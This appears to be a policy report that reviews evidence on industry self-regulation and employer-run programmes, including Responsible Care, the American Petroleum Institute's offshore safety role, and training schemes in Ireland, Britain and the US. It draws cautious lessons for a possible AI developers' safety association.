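American chemical and offshore oil companies gave safety work to the same associations that lobbied for them, whereas nuclear utilities inspect one another through INPO and leave most of their lobbying to a separate trade body. The chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, offers the better evidence because American plants have to report toxic emissions and serious accidents to the government, so economists could compare the programme's members with other firms.

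### What Responsible Care required

In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The Canadian chemical industry launched Responsible Care the next year, and the main American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it at the end of the decade. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, according to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000). Only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another.

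The association, which later became the American Chemistry Council, made the programme a condition of membership. Its roughly 180 member firms produced most of the industry's output. They accepted ten principles and six codes containing over 100 management practices. The codes covered emergency planning with local communities, pollution prevention, process safety, employee health and safety, distribution, and care for products after sale.

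The codes prescribed activities but let each company decide what results to aim for. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. King and Lenox note that a company could comply by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices.

Each year, every company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the report. The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never expelled one. A board member called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was part of the reason, since it often restricts the penalties competitors may impose on one another. The association relied instead on executives' embarrassment when they had to discuss poor results with their peers.

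In 1996 it added a voluntary review by people from other companies. The reviewers checked whether a company had suitable management systems, not whether it was breaking the law. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes a test of the programme's openness. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign organisation, telephoned 192 participating plants and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question. When the group repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the information.

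By 2002, government rules also covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988, according to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). The association rebuilt the programme around a general management system and made outside certification compulsory from 2005. Every member had to pass its first audit by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years. Accredited auditors visit the headquarters and some plants to check that the company sets goals, works towards them and reviews its progress, but they do not require any particular level of emissions.

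### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox used the government's Toxic Release Inventory to test whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit in each year, separately for each branch of the industry:

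expected emissions = α + β₁ × size + β₂ × size²

A plant's score was the standardised gap between its actual and expected emissions. A company counted as improving if the average score of its plants, weighted by size, fell from one year to the next.

Members improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was modest, at about a ninth of the standard deviation of companies' yearly changes. King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the programme began, and found that non-members sped up their yearly reductions by about 11 percentage points and members by less than two. One possible explanation is that the programme drew critics' attention to the companies outside it.

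The evidence that membership itself slowed improvement is weak. When King and Lenox controlled for each company's permanent characteristics, the difference was no longer statistically significant. However, that method relies only on companies that joined or left during the period, and there were few. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The study better supports the more limited conclusion that members did not improve faster than other firms.

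It also shows that members tended to be larger, better known and more specialised in chemicals, and that they polluted more than other companies of their size and type. Heavier polluters had the most to learn from their peers, but they also had the most to gain from what King and Lenox call a "smoke screen", because shared membership makes it harder for outsiders to tell good companies from bad ones.

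Comparing members with non-members can mislead because companies choose whether to join. The programme will look worse than it is if companies with persistent pollution problems are more likely to join, and better than it is if companies join when they already plan to clean up.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to solve this with instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a plant is in the programme but should not affect its pollution directly. In their example, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might persuade the company to join, which would bring its Louisiana plant into the programme too. The pressure in New Jersey should have no other effect on pollution in Louisiana, so any change there can be attributed to membership. This reasoning fails if Dow's engineers copy a cleaner process from one plant to the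 other.

The final version of the study, published in 2013, found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase would cancel roughly four years of progress. An earlier version, with a smaller sample, found no reduction on average and an increase of 7 to 9% in air pollution per employee under some methods. The direction of the result is therefore more reliable than its size.

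The results also depend heavily on the statistical adjustment. In the earlier version's unadjusted figures, members' air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year during the 1990s, while non-members' fell by 2.6%. An association could cite those figures accurately as proof of success.

### Did members have fewer accidents?

The same two economists found a much better result for safety in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital, and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 of these per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%. They estimated a reduction of 85.9% for accidents that involved chemical processes or breaches related to the programme's codes.

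Members had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 for non-members. The favourable result comes from an estimate of how many accidents members would have had without the programme. This study's instrument was hazardous air pollutants as a share of a company's toxic emissions. Federal law already required companies to cut these pollutants, so a company with a large share could meet the programme's pollution code at little extra cost and was more likely to join. The method assumes that the share has no direct connection with accidents. Equipment for capturing fumes is different from the guards and pressure controls that protect workers, which supports the assumption. But companies that handle more hazardous substances may run different processes, and the study's controls for plant size, inspections and pollution may not capture all the differences.

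Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, give more reasons for caution. The data contain only 304 accidents in 23,780 plant-years. The main result is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and the effect on fatal accidents is not significant. The model also predicts that, without the programme, members would have had 4.31 accidents of all kinds per 100 plants a year, but 6.70 accidents related to processes and codes. This is impossible because the total includes every accident related to processes and codes.

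A different method, which matched members with non-members that looked similar, put the reduction at 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year. This is less than a quarter of the main estimate but still large compared with the members' actual rate of 1.59. Matching cannot account for differences that the data do not record. Responsible Care probably prevented some accidents in its early years, but the 69% figure is too uncertain to use as a forecast for another industry.

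### Outside certification

Critics had blamed the programme's poor environmental results on the lack of outside checks, so the certification rule was a useful test. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with directly helping the programme achieve its promise. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the association's Terry Yosie defended the programme by pointing to new outside checks on security.

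Certification does not seem to have reduced pollution much. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared the change in members' emissions after the rule took effect with the change at other chemical plants over the same years, and found no statistically discernible effect on average. Li and colleagues made a similar comparison for accidents and found no significant effect either. They also estimated that membership as a whole did not significantly reduce accidents between 1995 and 2010. The early safety gains may have faded, or the rest of the industry may have caught up.

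| Outcome studied | Years | Plants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly improvement in toxic emissions | 1987–1996 | 3,606 | Chemical firms outside the association | Slower among members, or no clear difference |
| Toxicity-weighted pollution | 1988–2001 | 3,278 | Similar plants of non-members | 15.9% higher among members |
| Serious accidents | 1988–2001 | 2,963 | Similar plants of non-members | 2.99 fewer per 100 plants a year, or 0.66 with matching |
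| Emissions after certification | 1996–2010 | 821 | Change at non-members' plants | No discernible effect |
| Serious accidents after certification | 1995–2010 | 1,460 | Change at non-members' plants | No significant effect |

Outside audits may still be useful despite these results. Vidovic and colleagues point out that the two most systematic studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, found that certified plants cut pollution more than others. The Responsible Care audits were modelled on that standard, but by the time they began, the law already required most of what the original programme had covered. An auditor can confirm that a company has a procedure for setting targets, but cannot make it choose demanding ones.

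### Why pollution and safety could move in opposite directions

An explosion destroys the company's own plant, injures its staff, and raises its insurance and legal costs. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran use a figure of $26 million for the property damage from an average accident. Even by their smaller estimate, the programme would have saved about $170,000 per plant a year. Cutting toxic emissions can save a company little or nothing, because the neighbours bear most of the harm and the law did not regulate several of the chemicals involved.

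Preventing accidents and reducing pollution also differ in cost. A chief executive who has to sign a safety report and discuss it with other chief executives may start asking plant managers about hazards, and workers have good reason to cooperate because their own lives are at risk. Reducing pollution often takes more than managers' attention, because the company has to pay to redesign its process or buy treatment equipment.

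This explains why the programme might have reduced accidents but left pollution unchanged. An increase in pollution needs a further explanation, such as the smoke screen, in which campaigners and officials may have put less pressure on a company once it had the badge. None of the studies tested this directly. The pollution and accident studies also used different instruments and rest on different assumptions, so perhaps only one of the two effects is real.

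If the explanation is right, an association of AI developers would work best against dangers that hurt the developers themselves, such as the theft of a model. It would do less about harm to outsiders unless developers had to pay for it. A government could also measure that harm and publish the figures, as the US government did for chemicals with the Toxics Release Inventory. The inventory made it possible to discover that Responsible Care's members were not improving faster than other firms.

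### Drilling standards before the Deepwater Horizon spill

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and started a spill of more than four million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, a presidential inquiry, reported in January 2011. It criticised the American Petroleum Institute (API), which wrote most of the industry's safety standards and was also its principal lobbyist.

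The commission objected that API regularly opposed safety rules that would raise its members' costs, and that this had affected its standards, though it did not question API's technical knowledge. Industry representatives told the commission that the standards no longer reflected best practice. One described them as the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every operator could already meet.

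The Department of the Interior had long tended to adopt API's standards as federal regulations, so the level that API's members could agree on often became the legal minimum. A weak API standard therefore mattered more than it would have if the government had written its own.

When the well blew out, federal rules set no meaningful requirements for cementing a well or testing the cement, which helps keep oil and gas from escaping. The rules also did not cover the negative-pressure test, in which the crew lowers the pressure inside the well to see whether anything leaks in.

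From the early 2000s, API opposed the government's attempts to make every operator show that it had a complete system for managing safety and environmental risks. Many of the same companies already worked under such rules in the North Sea and Canada. The government announced such a rule for American waters in September 2010, five months after the explosion and almost two decades after Britain had adopted the approach. API also opposed changes to incident reporting that, in the commission's view, would have helped to identify risks.

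Between 2004 and 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones. The commission attributed this to differences in culture and regulation, since many of the same companies operated in both places. The comparison is suggestive, but it does not measure how many deaths resulted from API's influence. The remark about the lowest common denominator came from one unnamed representative, not from a systematic review of the standards. API's record of opposing particular rules is stronger evidence, because it does not depend on anyone's opinion of the standards.

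### The proposal for a separate institute

The commission wanted the industry to set up a safety institute, modelled mainly on INPO, to supplement government inspection. It thought API was unsuitable to run the institute because API works by consensus and had a record of opposing reform. In a passage quoted by ThinkProgress, it called API "culturally ill-suited to drive a safety revolution". The institute would need the industry's best technical expertise and could not appear to be compromised by other interests.

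Oil companies differ from nuclear utilities in ways that make such an institute harder to run. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* lists several: there are many more kinds of company, rigs move from place to place, and there can be more than one right way to drill a well. Companies would worry about revealing commercial secrets, and meetings between competing executives raise antitrust concerns that regulated utilities seldom face. But nobody may drill in federal waters without the government's permission, so the government could have made membership of an independent institute a condition of drilling.

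The commission also cited Responsible Care as a precedent and suggested that pressure from leading executives had made it work. King and Lenox had published their disappointing results on pollution more than ten years earlier. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran point out that no study had yet tested whether the programme reduced accidents. The commission therefore based its recommendation of self-policing partly on a programme that nobody had shown to be effective, although its argument for keeping safety work separate from a lobbying group did not depend on that example.

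API rejected the criticism. Erik Milito, its director for exploration and production, said the commission had cast doubt on "an entire industry based on its review of a single incident" and that companies had already taken significant steps to improve offshore safety (Van Ryan, 2011, *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements*). His objection has some merit against claims about the whole industry's culture, but the commission's evidence about API's lobbying covered many years and several rules.

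Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* reported that API was meanwhile developing its own safety programme for deepwater drilling. Later that month, the campaign group Oil Change International complained in *Compromised API set for key safety role* that the industry was pressing ahead despite the commission's warning.

### The Center for Offshore Safety

API founded the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011 as part of its own organisation. Its members are oil companies, drilling contractors and service companies. The Center helps them improve their safety-management systems, collects data on incidents and shares lessons among them. This resembles some of INPO's work, but unlike INPO, the Center does not send teams to inspect and grade every operator.

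The Center does have a role in compulsory inspection. A 2013 federal rule requires offshore operators to have outside firms audit their safety-management systems. Those firms need accreditation from a body that the federal offshore regulator has approved, and the regulator approved the Center. The Center, which is part of a lobbying organisation, therefore decides which auditors are qualified to check that organisation's members. SAFA would have similar power if it certified auditors of AI models.

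The industry defends the Center by saying that it works separately from API's lobbyists and can draw on API's experts and standards. The link to API is a real advantage, since a new institute would have had to recruit its own specialists and persuade competing companies to trust it. The regulator can also withdraw federal approval, which provides a check.

But a separate office does not guarantee that different people do the work. Holly Hopkins, a senior policy adviser at API, testified for the organisation before a congressional committee in 2015. She said that she had managed two of the four industry task forces on offshore safety after the spill and was extensively involved in writing API's standards (Hopkins, 2015, *Innovations in Safety Since the 2010 Macondo Incident*). She knew the subject, but someone who represents an industry before legislators may find it awkward to write a standard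 that implies the industry's current practice is unsafe.

It is hard to tell how much the Center has improved safety. The government made safety-management systems compulsory for all operators in the same year that API founded the Center, so any later fall in accidents could be due to either. A study would need reliable accident data for members and non-members and would have to account for which companies chose to join, as in the chemical industry.

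### Can a lobby also judge safety?

Lobbyists often try to persuade officials that a new rule is unnecessary. A strict private standard undermines that argument, because it shows that better practice is possible and gives officials a text to copy. An audit with damaging findings undermines it even more. An association that both lobbies and runs a safety programme therefore has a reason to keep its standards lenient and its findings private, even if its engineers are honest.

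Safety programmes can also serve as lobbying tools. The commission describes how American electricity companies that had opposed regulation of toxic coal ash offered a voluntary "Action Plan" instead. The Environmental Protection Agency held off on regulating. In 2008 an earthen dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash.

The main argument for combining the jobs is that there might otherwise be no safety programme. Jennifer Nash, in a chapter published by the US National Academies, observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government distrust. Members pay because they want to improve their industry's reputation and avoid regulation. An independent body would need another way to get money and members, such as a law or an insurer that requires companies to join.

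Complete separation from the industry may not be necessary. Utility executives control INPO, but its work does not include opposing safety rules. The US Navy shows that separation can work even inside one organisation. After losing the submarine Thresher and all 129 people aboard in 1963, it divided responsibility for safety among three groups. Managers responsible for cost and schedule may choose only from designs that a technical authority has approved, and a separate safety authority checks compliance. By 2011 the Navy had not lost a submarine certified under this system. Unlike members of an industry association, however, the Navy's managers cannot threaten to leave or withhold fees if they find the safety authority too strict.

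The Frontier Model Forum says it does not lobby, which puts it closer to INPO than to API. But most of its board members work in policy or public affairs at companies that do their own lobbying. If a government wanted the Forum to judge safety as well as exchange information, it could ask the companies to fill those seats with safety engineers and have somebody else decide what counts as safe enough.

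## Public training programmes handed to employers' bodies

Employers suffer when their workers lack skills, so an industry body has a better reason to run a training programme well than to restrain its members' pollution. Usually, the government pays a large part of the cost, and employers' bodies identify which skills are in short supply, then organise the courses or certify the people who complete them.

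*Do Workforce Development Programs Bridge the Skills Gap* (Dillon, Kahn and colleagues, 2025) traces the main argument for publicly funding training to the economist Gary Becker. Employers hesitate to pay for widely useful skills because a rival may hire the trained worker away. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a course costs €2,000 per trainee and makes a worker worth €3,000 more to any firm in the trade. If half of trainees soon leave, the firm that pays can expect an average of only €1,500 back, so it will not train anyone without a grant of at least €500 per trainee.

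If only one trainee in ten leaves, the firm can expect €2,700 and would train its staff anyway, so a grant changes only who pays for the training. Officials cannot easily tell the two firms apart, and managers at both would probably tell a surveyor they were pleased with the grant. Evaluators therefore have to find out what firms would have done without the money.

### How Skillnet Ireland finds out what firms need

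Skillnet Ireland, a state agency founded in 1999, funds networks of firms in the same industry or region. Firms in each network work out which skills they all need and buy the training together. The core programme had 69 networks in 2020. Established trade bodies also helped design particular schemes. For example, the Irish Exporters Association and two logistics bodies worked on a customs course for firms affected by Brexit, and the Small Firms Association helped set up a mentoring service.

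Most of the public money comes from a payroll levy on employers, which rose from 0.7% to 1% between 2017 and 2020. Employers owe the levy whether or not they join a network, so they cannot cut off the agency's funding by leaving. Member firms also pay part of the cost of their own courses. According to Indecon's *Evaluation of Skillnet Ireland in 2019-2020* (2022), the networks received €34.1 million in grants and €17.7 million from companies in 2020. They spent 19% of their budgets on management, below the 25% ceiling.

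The contribution from firms is a simple check on whether training is needed, because a company that pays 40% of a course's price probably wants it. The agency lowered the required share from 50% to 40% in 2019 to attract more firms. In the core programme, companies contributed €1.15 for every euro of public money that year, but only €0.68 in 2020, when the state also increased its support because of the pandemic. The lower price brought in more firms, but their participation became weaker evidence that they needed the training.

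Firms contribute only 20% under a second programme, which covers skills that industry will need in the future. In return, the application is stricter, and a network has to show clear demand from employers and a gap in existing courses. Networks can also use outside research. The technology industry's network designed courses around shortages identified by Ireland's Expert Group on Future Skills Needs, so the industry did not decide alone which skills it lacked.

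Firms outside the networks have less influence. Indecon asked the people who manage and promote the networks whether their sector or region had significant gaps in training, and they were roughly evenly split. There were some signs that gaps were more common in manufacturing, construction and agriculture. The national skills strategy calls for Skillnet Ireland to help develop tools that companies, especially small and medium-sized ones, can use to assess their own skills. This suggests that officials do not expect every employer to know which skills it needs.

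### Who gets the Irish training

Skillnet Ireland supported 24,370 firms in 2020, 32% more than the year before. That total includes 2,600 firms that took part in information briefings. Small and medium-sized firms (fewer than 250 workers) made up 94% of the total. About half of members had fewer than ten workers.

These figures do not show good targeting, because more than 99% of Irish firms are small or medium-sized. The agency reached 8.3% of such firms in 2020, about twice the share in 2013. Large firms were clearly much more likely to take part. The agency counted 1,272 large members in 2019, while the national statistics that Indecon cites imply that Ireland had only about 1,000 large firms, so the two counts evidently used different definitions. Small firms may have gained even less than the membership figures imply, because a firm that sends one person on a short course counts as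 much as one that trains hundreds.

The training also tends to reach people who already have a good education. In 2020, 47% of employed trainees whose qualifications were known had at least an honours degree or its equivalent. That may suit an agency that exists to make businesses more competitive, and another Irish scheme, Skills to Advance, focuses on people in lower-level jobs. But a government that wants to help the least qualified workers cannot assume that employers' networks will choose them.

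The share of training days that went to unemployed people fell from 23% in 2013 to 7% in 2020, partly because unemployment had fallen for most of that period. In 2020 the agency trained 4,239 unemployed people, two and a half times its target, but their average course shrank from 25 days to about ten, perhaps because teaching moved online during the pandemic.

Skillnet Ireland also exceeded its overall targets, delivering 613,691 days of training in 2020, 41% more than the government had asked for. The cost per day in its core programme had barely risen since 2017. These are good signs of efficient administration, but they don't measure whether the training made anyone more productive.

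For that, Indecon mainly asked participants. More than 80% of responding firms in every size class agreed that their network met their staff development needs. About 58% of managers credited the training with a significant improvement in their products or services. But only 545 of nearly 9,800 companies (5.6%) replied to the two main surveys. Firms that had belonged for years, presumably because they liked the service, may have been more likely to answer. Indecon acknowledges this possibility, and it sent many small firms a shorter questionnaire to encourage replies.

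Many firms also said they would have struggled to find similar training elsewhere. This comes closer to measuring what the subsidy changed, but the firms were guessing, and they benefit if the subsidy continues. The effect of the scheme for the unemployed is also unclear. Of the former trainees who replied, 78% had jobs, but there was no comparison group to show how many would have found work anyway.

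### Who defined the problem in Britain

The UK Commission for Employment and Skills (UKCES), a publicly funded body led by industry, launched two competitive funds in 2011. Only Sector Skills Councils, which represent employers in particular parts of the economy, could bid for the Employer Investment Fund. The Growth and Innovation Fund was open to any employers' representative body in England. Together, the two funds put £106 million into 120 projects, not counting some early development work.

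The bidders chose both the problem and the solution. They could use the money to set up training networks, develop qualifications, build online tools or match apprentices with employers, but not to pay for any particular person's training. UKCES hoped employers would pay to continue whatever proved useful.

Employers also had to contribute, in cash or in kind. *EIF and GIF Programme Level Evaluation* (Tu, Chhatralia and colleagues, 2016) put these contributions at £151 million. An earlier study of 111 projects, *Review of the Employer Investment Fund and Growth and Innovation Fund* (Mackay, Cook and colleagues, 2015), forecast just over £100 million. It left out one project with a £1 million contract that had reported an employer contribution of £37.1 million. A total that one doubtful entry can change that much is a poor measure of how badly employers wanted the projects.

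Sector Skills Councils led 85% of the projects that Mackay and colleagues reviewed. The councils were losing their regular government grants at the time and needed new income. Most of the bodies that Tu and colleagues interviewed described replacing those grants as a secondary motive for bidding, though applicants would be unlikely to call it their main one. Competing for the money may also have tempted bidders to promise too much. Tu and colleagues list over-ambitious targets among the projects' common risks.

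Employers did have some say. In a survey of firms that had used the projects, 44% said they had helped to design or set one up. In a national survey, 14% of employers had discussed or helped to design new qualifications or training. The gap is large, though the firms in the two surveys differed too much for a strict comparison.

The timing of the consultation and the choice of employers matter more. Before bidding, an employers' body typically consulted the firms on its own board. Mackay and colleagues describe the design process as mostly "top down", with employers commenting on ideas that the bodies had developed. UKCES's *Employer engagement in design and development of skills solutions* (2013) describes a related change, in which employers were no longer asked what they wanted but what they could contribute to an idea's success. The second question is a better test of commitment, but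 whoever asks it is assuming that somebody has already found the right idea.

Some bodies did investigate properly. One found that small firms avoided apprenticeships because they did not understand the rules, worried about the cost of administration and were nervous about committing to employ someone. It therefore offered advice on skills alongside its service for finding apprentices. Bodies that did this kind of research were better at choosing solutions than those that relied on general reports about their industry, though bodies that already knew their customers well could design good projects with less consultation.

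The programmes sometimes misjudged employers' needs in ways that were obvious to the employers. One told Tu and colleagues that most of the sector wanted better training at Level 3, roughly the standard of a school-leaving exam, but that its network was developing a postgraduate qualification. Another said a recruitment project had offered an accounting organisation three young people interested in hair and beauty.

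### Which British firms benefited

The funds mostly attracted employers who already trained their staff. In the first survey, 85% had arranged or paid for training in the previous year. In the follow-up survey, 69% of sites had fewer than 50 employees, compared with 95% of British employers. Manufacturers made up 38% of the sample but only 6% of employers nationally.

The sample may exaggerate this imbalance. Only 35% of the supposed beneficiaries could remember the project or the organisation behind it, largely because the employers' bodies had kept poor records, so the sample probably missed firms that had only used an online tool. But Mackay and colleagues also found small employers hard to reach. Visits from advisers who knew the industry worked better than websites, so reaching a small firm costs more per person trained.

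Projects did best against their targets for online courses created, people given careers advice and apprenticeships indirectly stimulated, and fell furthest behind on the number of people who found work. An employers' body can create as many online courses as it has money for, but it needs other people's cooperation to get someone a job. An association that reported on AI safety work could similarly publish many guides and tests without making any model safer.

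### Did firms train more?

Tu and colleagues went well beyond a satisfaction survey. They questioned about 900 beneficiaries and about 900 similar firms that had not taken part, in the summer of 2014 and again a year later. They then used a method called difference in differences, which subtracts the change among the comparison firms from the change among the beneficiaries:

effect = (beneficiaries in 2015 − beneficiaries in 2014) − (comparison firms in 2015 − comparison firms in 2014)

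The calculation gives the programme's effect only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without it. To make this more plausible, the researchers matched the groups on characteristics such as size, industry and past training. The figures below are percentages of each group's workforce.

| Measure | Beneficiaries, 2014 to 2015 | Comparison firms, 2014 to 2015 | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
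| Employees trained | 47% to 46% | 52% to 39% | 12 points higher |
| Employees who left, apart from redundancies | 9% to 11% | 10% to 10% | 2 points higher |
| Vacancies for apprentices | 3.2% to 2.3% | 1.5% to 2.7% | Reported as 0.8 points lower, though these figures imply 2.1 |

The beneficiaries seem to have avoided a sharp decline in training, but they did not train more people than before. The whole effect depends on the fall of 13 points among the comparison firms. Nationally, the share of employees receiving training rose from 62% in 2013 to 63% in 2015. The comparison firms were not meant to represent the country, and training fell by six points in information and communications, an industry well represented in the sample. Even so, the evaluation does not fully explain why similar firms outside the programme cut training so steeply.

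The timing of the first survey is also a problem. A before-and-after comparison should start before firms take part, but funding rounds covering 97 of the 120 projects had closed by May 2014, shortly before the survey. Many firms could already have changed their behaviour by then, in which case the comparison could have missed an early gain.

The researchers found no effect on training spending, staff proficiency, productivity or profit. They had not expected business performance to improve so soon, and they note that training can take up to seven years to pay off. The rise in departures fits Becker's theory, since better-trained staff may find it easier to leave, but employers might also have joined because they expected to lose people. The researchers had no evidence to decide between these explanations.

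By their own count, the projects stimulated more apprenticeships than planned, but vacancies for apprentices fell at the firms they supported while rising at similar firms. This may not be a failure, because firms that used the apprentice-matching services also had fewer vacancies that were hard to fill. Some may have found the apprentice they wanted, and a small firm seldom needs another until the first has finished.

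### What employers paid to keep

Interviewers followed nine of the employers' bodies in detail. Of their 28 projects, 14 had ended by the second round of interviews. Seven continued on a mixture of public or charitable money and fees from employers, five had private investors or sponsors, and in the other two, employers now dealt directly with training providers. A year earlier, Mackay and colleagues had expected about half the projects in the whole portfolio to last, some of them with more public money. Some projects had been experiments that nobody expected to continue.

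New standards and qualifications survived best. Once employers accepted a qualification, each new group of workers needed the certificate, which gave the employers' body a steady income. Sales do not show that a certificate measures skill, however. One small employer lost interest in a Level 3 qualification after hearing that everybody passed.

Small firms were least willing to pay for advice on which skills they lacked. The employers' bodies thought this advice useful, and it sometimes led a firm to take on an apprentice, but few firms would buy it on its own. Employers were also reluctant to pay for running networks, particularly when they organised the meetings themselves. Tu and colleagues concluded that this work would still need some public funding.

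Identifying training needs was therefore among the hardest parts of the programme to fund without the state, even though employers were supposed to be especially good at it. A private AI standards body that depended on fees could have a similar problem. Developers would have an obvious reason to buy a certificate that customers or courts recognised, but less reason to pay to search for dangers nobody had yet identified. Whoever funded such a body would have to pay for that search separately.

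### Grants without an association

Most American states offer training grants directly to firms, with no industry association in between. These grants help to show which targeting problems arise even without one. Dillon and colleagues studied 8,667 recipients in 18 states. A firm applies with a plan for training its workers and usually pays about half the cost. The median grant is $1,000 per trainee.

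The average recipient had about 225 workers, compared with about 20 at other firms, even though several of the states say they prefer small businesses. Recipients were also about three years older and more likely to be manufacturers. The very largest companies were not over-represented. The paperwork probably explains much of this pattern, because applying is worthwhile only for a firm with many people to train and staff to complete the forms.

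| Programme | How firms came to take part | Measure of size | Participants | Firms in general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skillnet Ireland, 2019 | Joined an industry or regional network | Share with fewer than 250 workers | 93% | More than 99% |
| British funds, 2015 survey | Used a project run by an employers' body | Share of sites with fewer than 50 workers | 69% | 95% |
| Grants in 18 US states | Applied to the state | Average number of workers | About 225 | About 20 |

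All three programmes favoured larger firms, so the employers' bodies in Ireland and Britain were probably not the only cause of the imbalance there. The measures differ too much to show whether an association makes the imbalance better or worse. A government that wants to reach small firms has to check whether they are taking part, whoever runs the programme.

In one respect the American grants were distributed in line with theory, as they were more common in labour markets where many employers compete for the same workers. A firm in such a market has most reason to fear losing the people it trains. For several years after receiving a grant, firms grew faster than others with a similar history of size and recruitment. They also advertised more jobs for less skilled workers and asked for less education and experience.

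Dillon and colleagues conclude that the grants did more than replace money that firms would have spent anyway. This is stronger evidence than a satisfaction survey, but firms' existing plans to expand could also explain the result. A company planning to expand has a particular reason to apply for a training grant, and its plans may not show up in its past size or job advertisements. The study compares firms that received grants with firms that did not, so it cannot show whether a state would do better by giving the money to an association.

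In Brazil's Pronatec programme, the state kept control of the training, but requests from firms shaped which courses it offered. A 2019 study by O'Connell and co-authors, as Dillon and colleagues summarise it, found that a public programme informed by employers had twice as large an effect on re-employment as a more traditional one. No employers' body ran the programme, so the result supports asking employers what they need but not handing them the programme. A government could use the same arrangement for AI safety by requiring developers to report the dangers they see and then letting a public agency or independent verifier decide what to test.

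## Farm and research programmes run through producer organisations

Farmers' cooperatives and industry research associations often distribute fertiliser, sell crops or choose which research to fund, as well as telling governments what they need. Public or donor money frequently pays for this work. Members know which pests, prices or production faults trouble them, just as employers know which skills they lack. A government also spends less dealing with one organisation than with hundreds of farms. Grain cooperatives in a 2006 Ethiopian survey averaged roughly 900 members, so a ministry could supply that many farmers through one office.

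The International Food Policy Research Institute's *Strengthening rural producer organizations* (2015) adds that small farmers need economies of scale and can get better prices by buying and selling together. Many African governments tried cooperatives after independence in the 1960s, but tied them to state planning and gave farmers little control. Reforms in the 1980s removed much of that system on the assumption that private traders would take over. Traders mostly did not do so for staple foods, and voluntary cooperatives began to fill the gap from the 1990s.

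### Who joins an Ethiopian cooperative

*Reaching the rural poor through rural producer organizations* (Bernard and Spielman, 2009) combined national survey data on Ethiopian households and marketing cooperatives, and found that poorer farmers tended not to join, and often had no part in decisions when they did, but might benefit indirectly. *Cooperatives for Staple Crop Marketing* (Bernard, Spielman and colleagues, 2010) gives detailed figures from a 2005 survey of 7,186 households and a 2006 survey of 205 cooperatives, 172 of which mainly marketed grain.

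Where a cooperative existed, only 17% of farm households belonged to one. Of the non-members, 59% thought the benefits did not justify the cost, and 39% said they had not qualified or the cooperative had not accepted them. Only 9% of cooperatives had ever refused anyone, so the entry conditions probably kept most of that 39% from applying. More than half of the cooperatives required members to buy a share and pay an annual fee. A share cost 45 birr on average, about $5 at the time, but could cost as much as 1,000. Many farmers were also wary because an earlier socialist government had forced farmers into cooperatives.

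Each additional hectare of land raised the probability of membership by 6 to 9 percentage points, in a country where the average holding was little more than one hectare. The effect weakened as farms grew, and the very largest farms were less likely to join. This makes economic sense, because selling together saves a household money on each sack, so a tiny farm with few sacks gains little, and a very large farm can already sell in bulk by itself. Literacy raised the probability of membership by 5 to 8 points.

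### Who takes the decisions

Nearly all the cooperatives let every member vote for the chair. Bernard and colleagues also looked at who took 16 kinds of decision, from admitting members to choosing a buyer. On average, only 19% of these decisions were open to all members. The share was 8% for technical matters, such as when to sell, and 38% for general ones, such as whether to start a new activity. A committee that follows the market can sensibly decide when to sell, but there is less reason to exclude members from general decisions. The share of general decisions on which cooperatives consulted their members ranged from almost none to almost all.

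Broad membership also had drawbacks. By the study's simplest estimate, a cooperative with twice as many members farming the same total area was about ten percentage points less likely to have sold any of their crops in the past year. Cooperatives that sold household goods or taught literacy attracted more members, but those members added to the work of running the organisation while bringing little land, and so little grain to sell. The government encouraged such activities by requiring cooperatives to put 1 to 5% of their earnings into a social fund. Bernard and colleagues suggest that a marketing cooperative can usually manage only two of three things: open membership, shared decisions and good marketing. Their evidence is mostly correlational, but it gives governments reason to be cautious about adding public tasks to an organisation simply because it already exists.

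### Whether poorer households gain

Members received prices 7 to 9% higher than similar farmers in comparable areas without a cooperative, but on average they did not sell a larger share of their harvest. Members with more land sold more, while those with little land may have kept more grain to eat. The comparison relied on matching, so it could miss differences in bargaining skill. Many members had no chance to benefit, because 41% of the cooperatives that were supposed to market grain had sold none in the past year.

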